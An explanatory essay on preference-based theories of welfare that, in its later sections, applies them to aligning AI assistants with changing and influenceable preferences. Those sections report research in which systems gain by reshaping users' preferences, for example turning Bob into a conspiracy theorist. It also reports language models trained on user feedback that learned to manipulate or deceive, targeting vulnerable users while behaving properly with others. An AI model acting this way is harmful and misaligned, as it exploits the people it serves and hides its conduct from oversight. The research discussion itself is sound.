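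Finally, some people want to harm others. The economist John Harsanyi, who thought that society should maximise the sum of people's utilities, excluded preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards others, which gives nobody a reason to help one person hurt another. This exclusion settles which preferences other people should serve, but not whether a spiteful person gains when a rival fails. The philosopher Wendell O'Brien notes that some theorists also exclude antisocial desires when they measure the person's own welfare. That seems unnecessary, since successful spite is objectionable partly because the spiteful person gains from it. Malice is therefore a stronger objection to serving every preference than to the preference theory of welfare.

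### What a better-informed self would want

The standard fix is to count only the preferences someone would have if she knew more and reasoned better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Richard Arneson's version, which counts the preferences she would have after thorough deliberation with full relevant information, in a calm mood and without reasoning errors.

The philosopher Peter Railton asks what this better-informed self would want for the actual person. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids. Railton has the informed self advise the actual one because the two need different things. An informed Lonnie would not need a book about dehydration, but he would want the actual Lonnie to read one.

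This deals well with Lonnie's mistake, but less well with the other cases. Parfit could know everything about the stranger and still want the cure. A sadist may know exactly how much pain he causes. Information about clean water might change what a villager wants, but someone who has learned to think she deserves little could know all about better lives and still not want one for herself.

David Sobel and Connie Rosati doubt that a fully informed self is possible. To compare a life as a lawyer with a life as a monk, Ivo would apparently have to know what each is like from the inside. But some lives feel the way they do partly because the person living them doesn't know about the alternatives, and Ivo can't experience that ignorance while remembering everything else. If he lived each life with no memory of the others and then recovered all the memories at once, his verdict might depend on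 which life he remembered most vividly. Anyone who had experienced so many lives might also be so unlike Ivo that that person's tastes had no authority over Ivo's choices.

It is also unclear how much information is enough. Vivid knowledge of digestion might put Nora off eating with other people for good. Most of us would say that the knowledge had distorted her preferences, but to say so we must already think that eating with friends is good for her. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that terms such as "full information" get their content from judgements about human flourishing, which preferences themselves can't supply. Choosing which errors to remove from someone's choices raised the same difficulty.

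A preference theorist could drop the appeal to better information. Murphy (1999) points out that objections like Sobel's and Rosati's would defeat the whole theory only if it needed that appeal. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, instead selects desires by separating what a person is merely disposed to try to get from what genuinely attracts her. If Ivo goes to a dull meeting because he promised to, he wants to go only in the first sense. This distinction may explain why getting what we want can leave us no better off, but it may not exclude a villager's modest hopes, since those may genuinely attract her.

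### Preferences as evidence

Daniel Hausman avoids these repairs by treating preferences only as evidence of what is good for people. They are good evidence only if the person is informed, is looking to her own interests, and is competent to judge. Lonnie's craving is poor evidence because he lacks information. Parfit's concern for the stranger isn't about his own interests, and neither is a sadist's wish to hurt someone. A villager who has never known anything better may be a poor judge of what she is missing.

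Hausman's view may not require a complete theory of welfare, though an obvious objection is that we can't know when preferences are good evidence of welfare unless we know what welfare is. People knew that thirst was usually a sign of needing water, and could recognise exceptions, long before anyone understood dehydration. In the same way, we can know that illness and loneliness are usually bad for people without knowing what all bad things have in common. A practical drawback of Hausman's view is that it gives an adviser no alternative ranking where the conditions fail, so the adviser has to look for other evidence, such as Nora's health.

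### When preferences change

Someone can meet all three conditions and still want different things at different times. One response is to give every period of life equal weight. John Rawls held that when something happens is not in itself a reason to care about it more or less. Parfit disagreed. He thought of a person as a succession of overlapping selves, connected by memory, character and interests. If the connections between Ivo now and Ivo at seventy are weak, giving less weight to the older man's preferences may be no more irrational than giving less weight to a stranger's.

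The philosopher L. A. Paul writes about experiences that change people in ways they can't foresee, such as having a first child. Ivo can't know what being a parent would be like for him, and becoming one might change what he cares about, so he can't decide just by consulting his present preferences about the outcome. Paul suggests that Ivo might instead ask whether he wants to find out who he would become.

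Richard Pettigrew's proposal is to take a weighted average of the utilities of a person's past, present and future selves. Suppose Ivo now gives childlessness a utility of 6 and parenthood 4. If he stayed childless, he would go on giving childlessness 6, but if he became a parent he would give parenthood 9. With a weight of 0.7 on his present self and 0.3 on his future self, parenthood gets

0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 9 = 5.5,

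so he should stay childless. With equal weights it gets 6.5, so he should have the child. The result depends on the weights, and also on putting both selves' utilities on one scale, which is as difficult as it was for Nora's and Ivo's lunches.

Giving all the weight to one self doesn't solve the problem. If Ivo would long for music as a lawyer and for the law as a musician, each career is worse than the other according to the preferences he would have in it. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* concludes that how good a life is for a person depends on how she feels about it while she is leading it, not on her preferences between that life and another. This avoids ranking each career below the other, but someone who has been taught to love a narrow life would also do well by that standard.

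### A helper that can change what it serves

The problem gets worse when whoever is satisfying the preferences can also change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might find that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice would then eat badly and be sincerely content, although this outcome would have horrified her at the start.

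Carroll and colleagues model such cases by treating the person's reward function as part of the situation that the system's actions can change. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob rates being shown one at −100 before he believes in them and at +100 afterwards. If he rates being left alone at 0, and each action counts as he rates it at the time, showing him three in a row scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the best plan is to turn him into a conspiracy theorist. They also prove, for simple cases with two reward functions, that a system that plans far enough ahead will alter the person if the altered person can give higher average ratings in the long run than the original person ever would.

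They compare eight possible objectives and find a fault in each:

| What the system serves | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Preferences at each moment | It makes the person easier to please |
| Final preferences | Any influence is allowed if the person ends up approving |
| Initial preferences | It keeps people as they were, even if they would have changed their minds |
| Preferences the person would have had without the system | It can't help anyone to develop better ones |
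| Current preferences, without altering how they develop | It can often do little or nothing |
| Preferences about the next step only | It may offer clickbait, which pleases now and disappoints later |
| One set of preferences that the designer thinks correct | The designer has to decide which set that is |
| Whatever all the person's possible selves rate at least as highly as inaction | Inaction may be the only option that qualifies |

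Serving people's initial preferences doesn't always keep them as they are, either. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. A system serving his initial preferences would make him a poet and keep encouraging him, however unhappy he became.

Carroll and colleagues suggest that training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers is closest to serving final preferences, because a flattering answer can win over the rater before she rates it. In the simulations reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024), language models trained on users' approval reliably learned to manipulate or deceive. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to target them and behaved properly with everyone else.

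The mathematics can't determine which influence is acceptable. If we replace the conspiracy theories with piano lessons, which Bob hates at first and later loves, the numbers stay the same but the influence looks like good teaching. Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either do very little or make contestable judgements about which changes are legitimate.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, prefer to make the judgements. They think inaction is too cautious a standard, because any system people use regularly will influence them. They propose limits on that influence, including that the system should not create too much conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values, and that she should still endorse the course of events when she looks back on it. But a contented conspiracy theorist could pass both tests, since the system gave him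 his final preferences. Only their further requirements would protect Bob, namely that his beliefs should be well grounded and that the system should not manipulate him. Those requirements concern how his preferences changed, and seem closer to what is wrong in his case.

Preferences also shift across whole societies. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) considers populations, where an AI system's effects also depend on how people differ and who influences whom.

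### What a ranking leaves out

A teacher has to decide whether to tell a pupil that she has no future in music, and two of his colleagues would prefer that he tell her. One thinks it would be dishonest not to. The other dislikes her and would enjoy her disappointment. They rank the two options identically, but because their reasons differ, there is little reason to expect them to agree about the next pupil.

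Words such as "honest" and "cruel" express what philosophers call thick concepts, which describe and evaluate at once. Calling a remark cruel says something about what it does to its target and also condemns it. "Better" is a thin concept, because it evaluates without describing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and thick concepts, so a ranking records the result and discards the reasons. They propose modelling decisions in three stages. A person evaluates the options separately by each concept that matters, weighs the evaluations against each other where she can, and then decides. The second stage can leave some options unranked.

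A ranking can hide outside pressure as well as whims. Edelman and colleagues note that if someone puts her career before her relationships, the ranking is the same whether she is ambitious or under pressure from her family. A ranking also does not distinguish progress from mere change. When a society comes to reject slavery, a record of its preferences shows only that the order has reversed.

In principle, a ranking need not discard reasons, because a long enough one would contain the missing information, as a preference theorist can point out. The two colleagues would differ over a case in which the truth would delight the pupil, and over many others. But nobody could collect such a ranking, and an observer needs to know that honesty might matter before thinking to ask about the cases that would reveal it. Someone's reasons are a much better guide than a few dozen comparisons to what she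 would want in a new situation. People can also discuss whether reasons are good or bad, which they cannot do with a bare preference.

### Aligning AI with something else

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a single score can work for a narrow task such as planning a trip, where people readily trade time against comfort. They propose that a general assistant should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant rather than the user's preferences, and that the people affected should agree on those standards. A good assistant admits uncertainty about what the user wants, helps her understand a hard choice without making it for her, and gives her lasting values more weight than a passing request. It lets those values develop without manipulating them, and may refuse to help her hurt someone. The researchers argue that companies already do something like this, since the people who compare chatbot answers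 for these companies usually judge how helpful or harmless an answer is, not how much they would personally like it.

This standard suits Alice better than any of the eight objectives. A good assistant might remind her why she asked it to refuse and then let her decide, or it might hold her to the original request. People who agree about what makes a good assistant could still disagree about which it should do. The standard doesn't resolve that disagreement, but it improves matters by letting people argue about it openly.

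Edelman and colleagues want AI systems and institutions to use more structured representations of values, which they call thick models of value. Such a model might require a value to be more than a means to something else, to connect to real situations or practices, to serve some recognisable function in people's lives, or to improve on an earlier value. In one existing method, a chatbot presents people with difficult cases, such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to when choosing a reply. A survey might collect slogans for and against abortion, while these interviews can produce criteria such as whether the reply is kind or supportive. But people who agree on kindness may still disagree about what a kind reply would be. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that work on thick models is still mostly theoretical.

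In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% relied on maximising utility. These figures probably overstate how common the approach is, because the sample came from papers that cite four well-known ones, at least three of which are about learning from human feedback. Smart and colleagues want researchers to draw on anthropology and study how particular groups of people live by their values. This would be hard to standardise, since two of them agreed only about 53% of the time when judging whether a paper's account of values was thick or thin.

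### The case for keeping preferences

Defenders of preferences have three main replies, the most practical of which is that preferences are tractable. A utility function is compact, and an engineer can test its predictions against choices and measure its errors. A standard such as "Be a good assistant" has none of these advantages until someone turns it into examples or rules, which will often involve asking people which of two answers is better. So even people who reject preferences as the goal may still rely on them as their main evidence.

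Neutrality matters most when people disagree about how to live. A system that counts preferences can serve a monk and a stockbroker without taking sides, whereas a list of approved values will favour whoever wrote it. But the system is only partly neutral, because someone has to choose which comparisons to ask about, which answers to discard as errors, and whether to count malicious preferences. Preference theorists still have the advantage of making fewer such judgements than their critics, though they can more easily overlook the ones they make.

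The strongest reply is that this view invites paternalism. If Nora's preferences don't determine what is good for her, someone else may claim to know better, and people with power over others have often made that claim for their own benefit. The informed-preference theory doesn't remove the danger, because an official can always say that Nora would agree if she knew more.

However, this argument is about who should decide, not about what welfare is. Nora's sister can believe that smoking is bad for Nora, tell her so, and still think it would be wrong to hide her cigarettes. Respecting a choice doesn't require believing that it benefits the person making it. An assistant could likewise let Nora buy the packet without learning from the purchase to offer her another.
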